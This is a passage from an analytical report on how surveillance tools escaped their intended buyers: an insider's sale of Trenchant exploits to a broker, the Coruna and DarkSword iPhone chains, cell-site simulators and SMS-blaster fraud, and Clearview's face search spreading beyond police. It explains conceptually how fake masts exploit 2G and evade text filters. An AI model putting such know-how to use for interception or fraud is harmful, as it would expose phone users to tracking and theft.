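Trenchant kept its most sensitive code on a network with no connection to the internet, which would have stopped many outsiders. But Williams was allowed to use that network, and he copied the code onto a portable drive. The first sale came two and a half years before Trenchant learned, in October 2024, that a foreign broker had part of one of its products.

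The company then had Williams oversee the employee conducting its internal inquiry. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network apart from a former employee's improper use of the internet. The company also suspected another employee of unauthorised outside work, and Williams told him he was suspended. Trenchant later fired the man, who denies stealing anything. In June 2025 Williams agreed to sell one more exploit for $500,000, days before meeting the FBI to discuss the thefts. He confessed that summer after agents confronted him with the evidence.

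By then the tools had spread beyond the first buyer. The US Treasury has identified the broker as Operation Zero and imposed sanctions on it, its owner and several associates. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, the Treasury said Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools "to at least one unauthorized user". According to Zero Day, Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, then sold at least one more tool.

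The sanctions may make it harder for Operation Zero to find suppliers and customers, but they can't recover the code. The sanctions were the first under a US law against the theft of trade secrets, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

### Did Williams sell Coruna?

Coruna and the Williams case became public within months of each other. Several people have suggested that Coruna was among the stolen tools, which is plausible but unproven.

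This account depends first on Trenchant having built the Coruna kit. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone-security company iVerify, thinks the code is "very likely" from US government tools because it resembles earlier modules that others have publicly attributed to the United States. The news site TechCrunch reported that two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes both accounts. The former employees' claim is more specific and fits with the notes in native English, but both employees are anonymous.

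The stolen components would also have to include parts of Coruna. The court records don't identify what Williams took, and the judge closed the part of the sentencing hearing that dealt with the harm to his employer and the intelligence agencies. He admitted to taking eight components, while Coruna has 23 exploits. One component might contain several exploits, or he might have sold only some of the kit, but both explanations are guesses.

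Williams was selling to Operation Zero from 2022 until June 2025, and Google saw the suspected Russian group using Coruna that summer, so the dates are consistent with the group having got it through him. But the US government hasn't said who bought the stolen tools from Operation Zero, so a sale to that group is also unconfirmed. Schneier writes that an employee seems to have sold Coruna "to the Russian government", which treats all these steps as a single sale. Williams admitted only to selling eight unnamed components to a private broker.

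Under the theory, an insider stole a government tool that later reached thieves on another continent through at least one broker and probably more. If the theory is wrong, two sets of closely guarded exploits leaked in the same few years, which would be worse for the companies that make them.

### Insiders, intruders, resellers and copyists

Another insider had tried this before Williams. In 2018 Israeli prosecutors charged a former NSO Group employee with stealing the code behind Pegasus and trying to sell it for $50 million in cryptocurrency. The prospective buyer alerted the company, and the police arrested the employee before any sale. NSO Group was lucky that he approached someone who would report him, whereas Williams found a broker that already had standard terms, advertised prices and its own customers.

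Insider theft can also lead to a dispute over who owns an exploit. *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a lawsuit accused a researcher of stealing trade secrets connected with an iPhone exploit, and a judge ordered the exploit taken down. A court can order code removed from a website, but it has much less power over anyone who has already downloaded it. If the flaw really is unpatchable, Apple can't stop those copies from working on existing phones.

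Intruders have caused larger single leaks. In July 2015 a hacker broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to a limited list of governments. The hacker published a huge archive of the company's emails, source code and exploits, which anyone with an internet connection could download. Within days criminals had added some of the exploits to their own attack kits.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying service. Nobody has publicly established whether the group hacked the agency, had help from an insider or found the tools on a carelessly used computer. One exploit it released in April 2017 targeted a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. In May, the WannaCry attack used that exploit to spread to more than 200,000 computers around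 the world, including many in British hospitals. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack.

WannaCry shows how much damage an exploit can do after a fix is available. The attack came two months after Microsoft released a fix, but many organisations had still not updated their machines, and WannaCry spread from computer to computer without anyone clicking on a link. The thieves using Coruna, by contrast, had to lure people to a website and relied on phones that were almost two years out of date.

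Resale usually follows another kind of leak. Operation Zero could resell the tools only because Williams had stolen them, so that case counts as theft. Coruna may also have been stolen and resold, or an approved buyer or a broker who held it lawfully may have diverted it.

Copying from an observed attack is harder to prove, because someone who bought an exploit and someone who captured it can end up with the same code. Google reported in August 2024 that Russian hackers had attacked visitors to Mongolian government websites with exploits identical or strikingly similar to ones that Intellexa and NSO Group had used earlier. It linked the campaign to APT29, a group associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service. Apple and Google had already fixed the flaws, so the attacks worked only on phones without the updates. Google could not determine how the hackers got the exploits, which they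 might have bought, stolen or recovered from an earlier attack.

A shared flaw is weaker evidence of a link than shared code, since two teams sometimes find the same flaw independently. Kaspersky made this point about Coruna, and linked Coruna to Operation Triangulation only after comparing their code. An outsider who learns about a flaw from someone else's attack and writes a new exploit for it is engaged in independent replication. Copying the working code from the attack is closer to theft, although it doesn't require breaking into the owner's network.

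### DarkSword

Two weeks after its report on Coruna, Google described DarkSword, another iPhone exploit chain that several groups were using. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that it had been used since November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The users included customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor, and a suspected Russian group that had also used Coruna.

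DarkSword was much more up to date than Coruna. It exploited six flaws, which Apple fixed in stages between July 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *DarkSword*. Some of the attacks Google saw in November therefore used flaws that Apple had not yet fixed, so even owners who had installed every available update were not fully protected.

The groups also had different versions of the chain. The group attacking people in Saudi Arabia used code that didn't properly handle a version of the iPhone's software released two months earlier. Google takes this as a sign that someone had written the code months before the group got it or started using it. The Russian group started later but used a version that covered fewer phones. These differences would make sense if the groups had bought the chain from a common supplier at different times, though Google doesn't say who wrote it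 or how each group got it.

This makes it difficult to say whether these groups' use of DarkSword was a leak. If the developer promised to sell only to approved governments, the Russian group's use suggests that the restriction failed. If the developer sold to anyone who could pay, the Russian group may have been an ordinary customer. The same exploit can also pass through both kinds of market, because a vendor that vets its own customers may buy from a supplier that doesn't.

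Control of the chain was then plainly lost. About a week after the chain became public, a version of it leaked onto the internet, according to Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "iOS* (2026). Antipov (2026) reported in *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп* that by August, seven or eight independent groups were using code that had accidentally reached GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Less than five months passed between the first known attack and the public leak.

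Apple had fixed all six flaws by the time of that leak, but many people had not installed the fixes. iVerify and another security company, Lookout, estimated in March that 220 million to 270 million iPhones were still running vulnerable versions of iOS, according to Claims Journal's *Researchers Uncover iPhone Spyware Capable of Penetrating Millions of Devices* (2026). They based the figure on public estimates of which versions people use, so it shows how many phones attackers could have reached, not how many they infected.

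Spies kept using DarkSword as well. In October 2026 the French security company Sekoia found hackers linked to APT29 delivering DarkSword and other exploits for flaws that phone makers had already fixed. The hackers had compromised several websites, including those of a US chemical industry association and a Bulgarian military-related site. For about a week they also tampered with a web analytics service that other sites used. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) quotes Sekoia as uncertain whether the hackers were targeting particular visitors or as many phones as possible. An intelligence service can collect widely and sort through the results later, so old exploits are of some use to it too.

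### Ordinary phones

Criminals may now infect more iPhones with leaked exploits than governments do with commercial spyware. In November 2026, iVerify published figures from people who had used its phone-checking service. It found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans by consumers and 0.7 per 1,000 in companies (Smalley, 2026, *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*). About 75% of the detections involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, and the rest involved commercial spyware.

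These figures can't show how common infection is among all iPhone owners. People who suspect a problem are probably more likely to check their phones, and iVerify sells protection against the threat it is measuring. The 75% share could also be too high, because criminals who attack thousands of phones are easier to catch than a government operator who attacks one and cleans up afterwards. Even so, the company scanned hundreds of thousands of consumer devices, and its results fit what other researchers have seen of the criminals' methods.

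One operation bought online advertisements that opened a page when tapped, and the page infected vulnerable iPhones as it loaded. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, connected the operation to more than 480 advertising domains and found that it had targeted people in over 47 countries between May and November 2026. The operators used exploit kits from the Coruna and DarkSword families, which others had written. They seem to have put their effort into buying advertisements and hiding their pages from inspectors.

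The victims differ from those of the governments described earlier. iVerify found that the infected phones in companies belonged largely to ordinary staff rather than executives, and that many attackers wanted passwords and cryptocurrency. Theft of cryptocurrency usually does less harm to a person than government tracking does to a dissident, so the number of infections doesn't show which kind of leakage is worse. But a count of the journalists and politicians targeted by approved users now misses a large group of people harmed by such tools.

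These people are also less likely to learn what happened. Apple warns users it believes are targets of spyware, but iVerify found that owners of phones infected with Coruna or DarkSword had received no warning (Antipov, 2026, *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов*). Installing the latest update closes the flaws these kits rely on, but it doesn't recover passwords, photographs or money already stolen.

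## Did police keep their monopoly on cell-site simulators?

American police lost their monopoly on cell-site simulators because outsiders built their own, which is not how Trenchant lost its exploits. Outsiders could do this because the devices exploit a weakness in the phone network that anyone can reach. A researcher demonstrated a home-made version in 2010, before the United States finished setting rules on who could buy the police model. Since then, fraudsters have driven fake phone masts through cities on several continents.

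### How the device works

A mobile phone connects automatically to the mast with the strongest signal and may switch masts dozens of times a day. A cell-site simulator broadcasts a stronger signal than nearby masts, so phones within range connect to it instead. Each phone then sends the simulator its IMSI, a unique number that identifies the subscriber to the network.

Police who know a suspect's number can wait for it to appear and follow the signal. If they don't know it, they can collect the numbers of all the phones around the suspect in several places and see which one keeps turning up. Officers have testified that they located phones to within six feet, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

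The underlying weakness is in 2G, the mobile network generation from the early 1990s. A 2G network checks the phone's identity, but the phone has no way to check the network's, so it can't distinguish a real mast from a false one. The mast also controls whether the connection is encrypted. Later generations require checks in both directions, but most phones can still fall back to 2G, and a false mast can make them do so.

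### The American restriction

Harris Corporation, the Florida company that makes the Stingray, needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to sell the device to local police, because the FCC regulates devices that transmit radio signals in the United States. Harris itself asked the FCC to restrict sales. An April 2011 letter, quoted by Musgrave (2014) in *FCC correspondence with Harris Corp. re*, proposes that only federal, state and local public safety and law enforcement officials may buy the devices, and that state and local agencies coordinate with the FBI before buying or using one. Techdirt's *FCC Denies It Requires Law Enforcement To Sign A Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2014) traces the request to May 2010 and reports that the FCC granted it in 2012.

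The FBI used its coordinating role to make police sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could get a device. The FCC correctly said in 2014 that it did not require these agreements, but its rule made every local buyer go through the FBI, which did.

A court ruling in March 2015 forced the sheriff's office of Erie County, New York, to release its agreement in full. Cato reports that the agreement imposed eleven conditions. One required the office to seek dismissal of a criminal case, if the FBI asked, rather than disclose information that might compromise the device. In a 2014 affidavit quoted by Vox, the FBI justified the secrecy by saying that criminals and terrorists who understood the technology could "develop defensive technology, modify their behaviors" and otherwise evade it.

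The FCC's conditions limited who could own the device but not how they could use it. Harris had told the FCC in 2010 that police would use it only in "emergency situations", according to a letter from the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Yet Cato found public records of thousands of uses without a warrant in routine police work. The Heritage Foundation's *Geolocation Technology and Privacy* reports that police in Baltimore alone used the technology 4,300 times from 2007, while Schneier's *The Further Democratization of Stingray* (2015) puts the number at more than 25,000. Routine use broke neither FCC condition, but it went far beyond what Harris had described.

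### Pell and Soghoian's argument

Pell and Soghoian (2014), in *Your Secret Stingray’s No Secret Anymore*, argued that this arrangement could not preserve the government's monopoly. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The device exploits a weakness in the phone network, which is open to anyone with the right equipment.
2. High cost did most of the work of keeping that equipment in government hands, and the cost was falling fast.
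3. Officials who want to keep using the weakness treat it as a secret, so the public and Congress put little pressure on anyone to repair it.
4. Foreign governments, criminals and private snoops will therefore acquire the capability while the network is still vulnerable to it.

They concluded that Congress should concentrate on securing the network instead of outlawing the technology.

Radio scanners are a precedent for cell-site simulators. In the early 1990s, most American mobile phones were analogue and transmitted calls unencrypted, so anyone nearby with a shop-bought scanner could listen. Congress banned the sale of new scanners that could pick up phone calls, but the ban didn't cover the millions of capable scanners people already owned, and calls were still unencrypted. Callers got real protection when phone networks later went digital and encrypted calls.

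The comparison is good but not exact. Scanners were already a mass-market product when Congress acted, while the Stingray was rare and expensive, so a restriction could still prevent more of its spread. A cell-site simulator also has to transmit, so police with the right equipment can trace it, whereas a scanner only receives, which makes its owner almost impossible to find. Banning the misuse of simulators is therefore easier to enforce than the scanner ban was, at least if somebody is looking for their signals.

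### From a home-made device to a finished product

At the Def Con hacking conference in 2010, the researcher Kristin Paget demonstrated a home-made simulator that cost $1,500. That was about one percent of the price of a Stingray, according to *Secret No More*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of Pell and Soghoian's article. Harris had asked the FCC for the sales conditions only that year. By the time the FCC granted them, anyone who followed hacking conferences knew that an outsider could build the device.

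Someone who could build a simulator could not necessarily run it well. OpenBTS (2009), a blog about free software for running small mobile networks, had argued the year before that operating one without getting caught "is an art" requiring engineering skills that few hobbyists had. The post also predicted that most countries would tightly regulate any ready-to-use version.

The post was more accurate about skill than about regulation. In 2015 Schneier linked to a simulator for sale on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba and to another from an Israeli company, advertised as working on 2G, 3G and 4G networks. By 2017 the price on Alibaba had dropped below $2,000, according to Schneier's *Surveillance and Our Insecure Infrastructure*. Later criminal cases leave little doubt that working devices were on the market, though the advertisements alone don't prove it. The *SMS Blasters Briefing Paper*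 (2026) from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, says that sellers openly advertise machines that configure themselves and require no technical expertise.

So the price fell years before the need for skill disappeared. Schneier reported in 2015 that people in China were already using simulators to send spam, but GSMA dates the model that appeared in France to 2021, and British police made their first arrests in 2024. At least ten years therefore passed between Paget's demonstration and widespread criminal use outside China.

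The restriction might partly explain this delay, since it kept Harris from selling a polished product to everyone. Fraudsters may also have had little use for a fake mast while they could send scam texts cheaply through the ordinary network. Once operators got better at blocking those texts, a fake mast became worth buying because it bypassed their filters.

### Unexplained signals in Washington

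In March 2018 the Department of Homeland Security (2018) told Senator Ron Wyden that it had seen activity in the Washington area that appeared "consistent with" cell-site simulators. WGBH's *Feds Say They've Detected Apparent Rogue Spy Devices In D.C* (2018) reports that this was believed to be the US government's first public acknowledgement of such devices in the capital.

The detections came from a 90-day trial that began in January 2017 and used a contractor's equipment, an official told the Associated Press (*Feds acknowledge cellphone spying devices in D.C*, TribLive). Some were near the White House, according to a later letter reported by CNN (*Cellphone surveillance detected near the White House, DHS says*, WSVN). The Department of Homeland Security had also seen similar signals outside Washington. It had not confirmed that they came from simulators or identified anyone operating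 them, and it said it had no means of its own to detect the devices.

Many police forces and federal agencies in Washington own simulators lawfully, and some of the signals could have been theirs. Others could have come from foreign intelligence services, which can build their own simulators and don't need to get around a rule on American sales. The episode is therefore weak evidence of leakage.

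The FCC set up a task force on unauthorised simulators in 2014, according to The Register's *Hold the phone* (2018). Four years later, the Department of Homeland Security still couldn't tell a senator whose devices were operating in the capital. Four senators from both parties then asked the department to publish unclassified slides on the subject that it had already shown to other federal employees (Wyden, Gardner and colleagues, 2018).

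### India's late restriction

India tried to restrict phone-interception equipment after companies had been importing it for years. The equipment included both cell-site simulators and passive interceptors, which listen to calls without imitating a mast. In July 2010 the government moved it from an open import licence to a restricted list. Public notices in 2011 and 2012 ordered anyone who held such equipment to declare it and warned of up to three years in prison for possession, according to *Off Air Interception* (2012), a minister's written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament.

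Customs officials counted 73,000 sets imported over a decade, according to *The listeners* (2012), an Indian Express editorial. State governments had handed in about a dozen. The import count surely overstates the problem, because telecom companies use some of the same equipment in their ordinary work, as the government said in another Lok Sabha answer. Governance Now's *Forty five telecom companies to face govt action* (2012) reports that 45 companies had yet to surrender equipment. Some of the companies under scrutiny appeared to sell lighting, according to the broadcaster NDTV, and four private firms in the state of Haryana admitted having the machines.

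In August 2014 the government said that no private person or company had reported equipment in response to its notices, according to Lok Sabha's *Off Air Interception Equipment* (2014). The Haryana firms may have made their admissions some other way, or the government's answer may have been incomplete. The government was asking owners to identify themselves while threatening them with prison, so the poor response is unsurprising.

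### Fake masts and text-message fraud

Fraudsters mostly use a type of simulator called an SMS blaster. It makes nearby phones connect to it, sends each one a text that seems to come from a bank or a government office, and then lets the phone return to the real network. The text links to a fake website that collects passwords or card details. Because the text never passes through the mobile operator's network, the operator can't filter it.

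GSMA lists press reports of confirmed cases in 23 countries or territories. Singapore and Canada, which are not on that list, have since announced cases.

The Singapore case shows that operating a blaster takes little knowledge. A Malaysian man in debt to unlicensed moneylenders agreed to drive around with one in his car for 1,000 ringgit (S$311) a day. His recruiter taught him to set it up. Alkhatib (2026), in *Man who drove around S’pore with ‘blaster device’*, reports that the man sent more than 10,500 phishing messages between 13 October and 18 November 2025. Over 31,000 phones came within range. In September 2026 a court sentenced him to 21 months in prison.

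The court heard of one victim, who lost just over S$1,800. The driver's promised wages alone would have come to about S$11,500 over those five weeks. Either the scheme lost money or, more likely, it had other victims who were never identified.

Complaints are also a poor measure of this fraud's scale. In Hong Kong's first such arrest, police had received 28 complaints about a machine that had sent an estimated 10,000 or more messages, according to Commsrisk's *SMS Blaster Smishing Fraudster Arrested in Hong Kong*.

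British courts have dealt with both drivers and organisers:

- In July 2024 a man received 21 weeks in prison in what the City of London Police (2024) thought was the first investigation of its kind in the country.
- In June 2026 a court sentenced an organiser in London to four years. He had recruited a man with gambling debts to drive the machine around, and claimed at trial that it was for advertising, according to the City of London Police.
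- In August 2026 another man received three years and eight months. Police found 7,859 stolen card details on his phones, as reported in ISPreview's *Lancashire Man Sent to Prison for Operating Rogue UK Cell Phone Tower* (2026), though he need not have collected all of them with the blaster.

In Toronto, the machines also interfered with the phone network. Police charged three men with 44 offences in the spring of 2026, after investigating blasters that had operated from vehicles for several months. Fanfair reports in *Unprecedented SMS Blaster Arrests*, written for the Toronto police, that tens of thousands of phones connected to them. Investigators counted more than 13 million times when phones could not connect properly to a real mast. This could have blocked emergency calls, though the police did not say that any call had failed.

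Arrests have not ended the trade. In August 2026 Malaysian police detained a 65-year-old man on suspicion of carrying a fake mast in his vehicle and targeting travellers between Malaysia and Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian authorities stop SMS phishing scam targeting Singapore-JB travellers* (2026). *Inside SMS Spoofing* (Baluis, 2026) found that the scams were outpacing policy and enforcement in the Philippines.

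### Did the restriction itself fail?

A defender of the American rules could reply that they governed police devices and that the fraudsters used other equipment. No account of these prosecutions traces a machine to a police force or to Harris, and GSMA describes the blasters as products made for sending texts. If the aim was only to keep Stingrays out of the wrong hands, the FCC's condition may have worked well.

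The United States is also missing from GSMA's list of countries with confirmed press reports, although sellers have claimed activity there. The American restriction might have helped keep the machines out. But the US couldn't detect simulators in its own capital in 2018, so it could easily have missed some since.

The fraud cases also don't show that criminals can do everything police can. Sending the same text to every phone in range is easier than finding one person in a block of flats. But every message a blaster sends reveals its use, while private tracking can stay hidden, as it did in Sophia's case. Prosecutions are therefore much better evidence about fraud than about private surveillance.

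This reply works as a defence of Harris and the police, but the police still lost their monopoly. The restriction was supposed to prevent "the proliferation of surreptitious law enforcement surveillance equipment", in the words of Harris's request, and equipment that works on the same principle proliferated anyway. The equipment used in these frauds was developed independently, so better vetting of police buyers or tighter storage of their devices would not have prevented them.

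### What secrecy cost

Some prosecutors gave up strong cases to avoid discussing the device. In 2013 police in Tallahassee, Florida, arrested several men for robbing a drug dealer at gunpoint and found them with the drugs and the dealer's phone. The charge carried a minimum of nearly three years in prison. Cato recounts that when the judge demanded to know how police had found them so quickly, prosecutors offered the men probation instead of explaining. Police in St. Louis dropped a case for the same reason, according to Schneier. In 2014 federal marshals seized records from the police in Sarasota, Florida, before the ACLU could obtain them.

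The FBI's argument for secrecy has some force. Cato replies that terrorists and drug kingpins have long known that using a phone can expose them, but the Tallahassee robbers evidently didn't know this, since they kept the dealer's phone. Secrecy probably did help police find ordinary criminals, but it became a liability once a defence lawyer asked how police had found the defendant.

The delay in repairing the network may have done more harm, though it is harder to blame on secrecy. Chicago Policy Review notes that AT&T and T-Mobile were still protecting calls on their American 2G networks with A5/1, an encryption method from 1988. Researchers had shown serious flaws in it more than a decade earlier. Schneier says US agencies and their foreign counterparts pressed standards bodies not to adopt strong security. In 2018 the digital rights group EFF accused the government and phone companies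 of "sitting on their hands".

Phone companies had their own reasons to delay fixing the weakness, since replacing old equipment is expensive and some customers keep old phones for years. The same weakness persisted in many countries where local police had never signed an agreement with the FBI. Secrecy probably reduced the pressure for repairs in the United States, but Pell and Soghoian's third premise doesn't explain the worldwide delay by itself.

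### Repairing the network instead

The most obvious fix is to switch off 2G on phones as well as networks, because phones that still support 2G can connect to a fake 2G mast even after phone companies close their own. GSMA reports blasters in countries that had already closed their 2G networks.

Phones can instead block some connections to cell-site simulators. Google added a setting to Android 12 that turns off 2G, and one to Android 14 that rejects unencrypted connections. These settings block the usual route for fraudulent texts, but only on phones that have them and whose owners turn them on. Standards bodies have also approved changes to 4G that make it harder for a simulator to push a phone onto an older network, but these will take years to reach every phone in use.

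Many 5G services offer less protection than the name suggests because they still rely on 4G signalling, and GSMA says the same methods of capturing phones work on them. On full 5G networks, phones can encrypt the IMSI before sending it, which would make it much harder to identify people in a crowd. But until phones no longer need older networks, a determined simulator operator can try to force them back onto one. The problem of fraudulent texts is therefore closer to being solved than that of location tracking.

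Repairing the network would also weaken the police's own simulators. Schneier accepts this because everyone shares the same network, so the choice is between "a world where everyone can spy, or a world where no one can spy". But this overlooks phone company records, which police used to track phones before they had Stingrays and could still use with a court order on a repaired network. Police would lose the ability to search for a phone without the company's help, which would slow some investigations, but fraudsters and stalkers would lose much more because they can't get a court order.

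## Did face search stay with law enforcement?

Face search did not stay with law enforcement. Clearview AI, the best-known seller, gave accounts to shops, banks, investors and friends before it claimed to serve only the police. By the time lawsuits had pushed it to do so, anyone could pay for a similar search on a public website. As with cell-site simulators, outsiders had built their own version, and they built their face search tools from photographs already on the open internet.

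### How a face search works

*Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, a case note from the London barristers' chambers 11KBW, explains that the face-search company Clearview automatically copies photographs of faces in bulk from the public internet, maps each face as a vector and stores the results in a database that its clients can search.

A vector here is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that a neural network produces from the picture. Engineers train the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person, even if the lighting or hairstyle has changed, and different lists for different people. When a user uploads a photograph, the software turns that face into a list too, measures how far it is from each stored list, and returns the closest pictures with links to the pages they came from. The software doesn't need a record of anyone's name, because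 the page often gives it.

A larger collection of pictures contains more of the people a user might look for, but also more lookalikes. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in ten million comparisons. A search through 3 billion pictures would then return about 300 wrong faces, and a search through 30 billion about 3,000. The company can reduce these errors by requiring closer matches, but the software will then miss some correct ones.

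Researchers have published face recognition methods and free software, so a newcomer doesn't have to invent anything. The scarce parts are a huge collection of photographs and the willingness to sell searches of it. Clearview had about 3 billion faces in January 2020 and later 30 billion, the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill told EFF. The company also spent nearly $1 million trying to buy 690 million arrest records and 390 million arrest photographs, according to 404 Media's *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots*.

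### The companies that held back

Google had face search technology by 2011. Its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a conference that May that "we actually built that technology and we withheld it", as quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*. He thought it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. In *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* (2023), Hill told Allyn that Schmidt withheld it because he feared what someone like a dictator might do with it.

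Facebook built a similar tool. Around 2017, Facebook engineer Tommer Leyvand wore a prototype on his head that could have reminded people of a colleague's name. Six years later Facebook, by then called Meta, had not released any version of it, according to Hill's reporting, quoted in Schneier's *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition* (2023). Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told an internal meeting in 2021 that recognising a person at a dinner party would be "hugely controversial", according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*.

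Facebook also had a financial reason for caution, as it had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under an Illinois law on biometric data. In November 2021 it shut down the system that recognised users in photographs posted on its site. More than a third of its daily users had switched it on, and the company said it would delete over a billion people's face templates, according to Reason's *Facebook Is Shuttering Its Face Recognition System*.

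No contract or export licence backed this restraint, and each company could bind only itself. Facebook kept its own face search tool private, but the photographs stayed online, and a start-up called Clearview built a search tool with pictures from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and other sites. Clearview already had billions of pictures when Facebook and Google sent it legal demands to stop collecting them.

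### Clearview's customers

In February 2020 Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said on television that the app was "strictly for law enforcement". Later that month BuzzFeed News published an analysis of internal company records listing about 2,900 institutions. People at 2,228 of them had opened an account and run at least one search, for a total of nearly 500,000 searches in 27 countries.

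More than 200 of the organisations were companies. Several organisations disowned the searches recorded under their names.

| Organisation | Searches in Clearview's records | Relationship with Clearview |
|---|---|---|
| New York Police Department (NYPD) | More than 11,000 | The department said it had no contract, and that its practices neither authorised nor specifically prohibited such services |
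| Macy's, a department store chain | More than 6,000 | Listed as a paying customer |
| Gavin de Becker and Associates, a private security firm | More than 3,600 | Listed as a paying customer |
| Kohl's, a department store chain | More than 2,000 | Had 11 accounts |
| Bank of America | More than 1,900 | The bank said it had never been a client |
| Home Depot, a hardware chain | Nearly 100 | The company said it did not use Clearview |

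Clearview's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, replied that there were "numerous inaccuracies in this illegally obtained information" but did not say which figures were wrong, and declined to say more because of a federal investigation. BuzzFeed News says it authenticated the records, and several organisations that first denied using the app found accounts when they asked their staff. These admissions are good evidence that the list was broadly right.

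Companies made up about 9% of the organisations that had run searches. The four companies with the most searches in the table account for just under 3% of all searches. Clearview's business was therefore mostly with public bodies, as Ton-That had implied. But Clearview keeps a log of every search, so it must have known that its tool was not "strictly" for law enforcement.

### Free trials and friends

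Most organisations on the list used free trials, which usually lasted 30 days. Clearview offered these to individual officers with a police or government email address and encouraged them to invite colleagues. An officer could start searching without a purchase order, training or a superior's permission. The Toronto police ran more than 3,400 searches from about 150 free accounts. Two American high schools also appear in the records, with one account each and no more than five searches.

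The trials also weakened police departments' control over their own staff. The police in Raleigh, North Carolina, had paid for Clearview but dropped it after the company did not fully comply with an audit. Some officers then signed up for free trials and kept using it. In New York, officers continued to use the app after the NYPD's trial contract ended in March 2019, according to SPLC's *Hard Right-Linked Clearview AI Asked NYPD to Woo Non-Profit* (2022).

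Clearview's code of conduct required users to have their employer's authorisation. But the company set up a sign-up process that let officers join without it, so it is hard to put all the blame on the officers.

Private individuals got access to Clearview through its founders. One was the supermarket owner John Catsimatidis, a friend of co-founder Richard Schwartz. In October 2018 Catsimatidis saw his daughter in a Manhattan restaurant with a man he didn't know. He had a waiter photograph the man, uploaded the picture to Clearview and within seconds learned that the man was a venture capitalist from San Francisco. The Irish Times' *Clearview*, a reprint of New York Times reporting, describes investors, clients and friends using the app at parties and on dates for more than a year before the public heard of it.

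One investor, Hal Lambert, showed the app to his friends, but when they asked how they could get it, he told them they couldn't. An AI expert who had helped Clearview with an accuracy test kept the app on his phone afterwards and ran dozens of searches as a hobby, though he said he asked people's permission. Ton-That said the company had given trial accounts to current and potential investors and "other strategic partners" so they could test the technology.

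Clearview's promise to serve only the police came late, so the private use in these accounts was not necessarily diversion. When Clearview developed the service in 2017, its founders didn't know who would pay for it, and they approached property companies, banks and retailers. Catsimatidis was using the app about a year later. For at least part of that period Clearview had no police-only rule to break, so its early history is better evidence that the company misrepresented its customers than that a restriction failed over time.

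In February 2020, Clearview also admitted that an intruder had stolen its customer list. Its lawyer, Tor Ekeland, said its servers "were never accessed". The theft did not leak the face search capability, because a customer list doesn't let anyone search for a face.

### What police did with their accounts

In 2024 the police department in Evansville, Indiana, reviewed its Clearview searches and found that an officer had entered real case numbers to disguise personal searches. The officer resigned. The department's administrator, a role that Clearview's code of conduct requires, did the review. A system that only checks whether a user has entered a case number would have allowed the searches.

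Government inquiries have found wider problems. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 because some employees had used Clearview without authorisation. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police had said that it used Clearview mainly to find child victims of online sexual abuse, but Canada's federal privacy commissioner found in the same year that the force could not satisfactorily account for the vast majority of its searches.

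Neither inquiry produced a rate of misuse. An unexplained search may have served a real investigation that nobody recorded, so the Canadian finding measures poor record-keeping. Similarly, Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law School said the public can't know whether all of the NYPD's 11,000 searches served a police purpose. Officers have misused other police databases in the same way, including some that keep better records.

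### The American settlement

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several Illinois groups, including ones representing survivors of domestic violence, sued Clearview in May 2020. They relied on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to notify people and get their written consent before collecting their faceprints. The court signed the agreed order on 11 May 2022, according to the ACLU. Its main terms, set out in the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* and in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Clearview and ACLU Reach Settlement to Limit Access to Photo Database* (2022), are as follows:

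- Clearview may never give private companies or individuals anywhere in the United States access to the database, paid or free, apart from narrow exceptions in the Illinois law.
- It may not give access to government employees who are acting outside their official capacity.
- For five years it may not serve Illinois state or local agencies, including the police, or any private organisation in Illinois.
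- It must stop offering trials to individual officers without their employers' knowledge or approval.

Illinois residents can also upload a photograph to have their faces blocked from search results. Federal agencies and the police in the other 49 states can still buy the service, and the five-year limits in Illinois are due to end in 2027.

Clearview called the result "a huge win" and said that it would make no changes to its business model, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*. Clearview had told a court in 2020, while facing lawsuits, that it was cancelling private customers' accounts, so by 2022 the settlement mostly required what it was already doing. But the court order meant that Clearview could no longer drop that policy if it needed money. The ban on trials for individual officers also ended a practice through which many accounts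 had spread.

Since Clearview hosts its tool, it could carry out the ban on private customers simply by closing their accounts.

### European fines and the British dispute

European regulators objected to the collection, whoever the customers were. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no office or customers in the European Union and that the decision was unenforceable. It had users there earlier, as the records from 2020 include organisations in France, Italy, the Netherlands and at least ten other EU countries.

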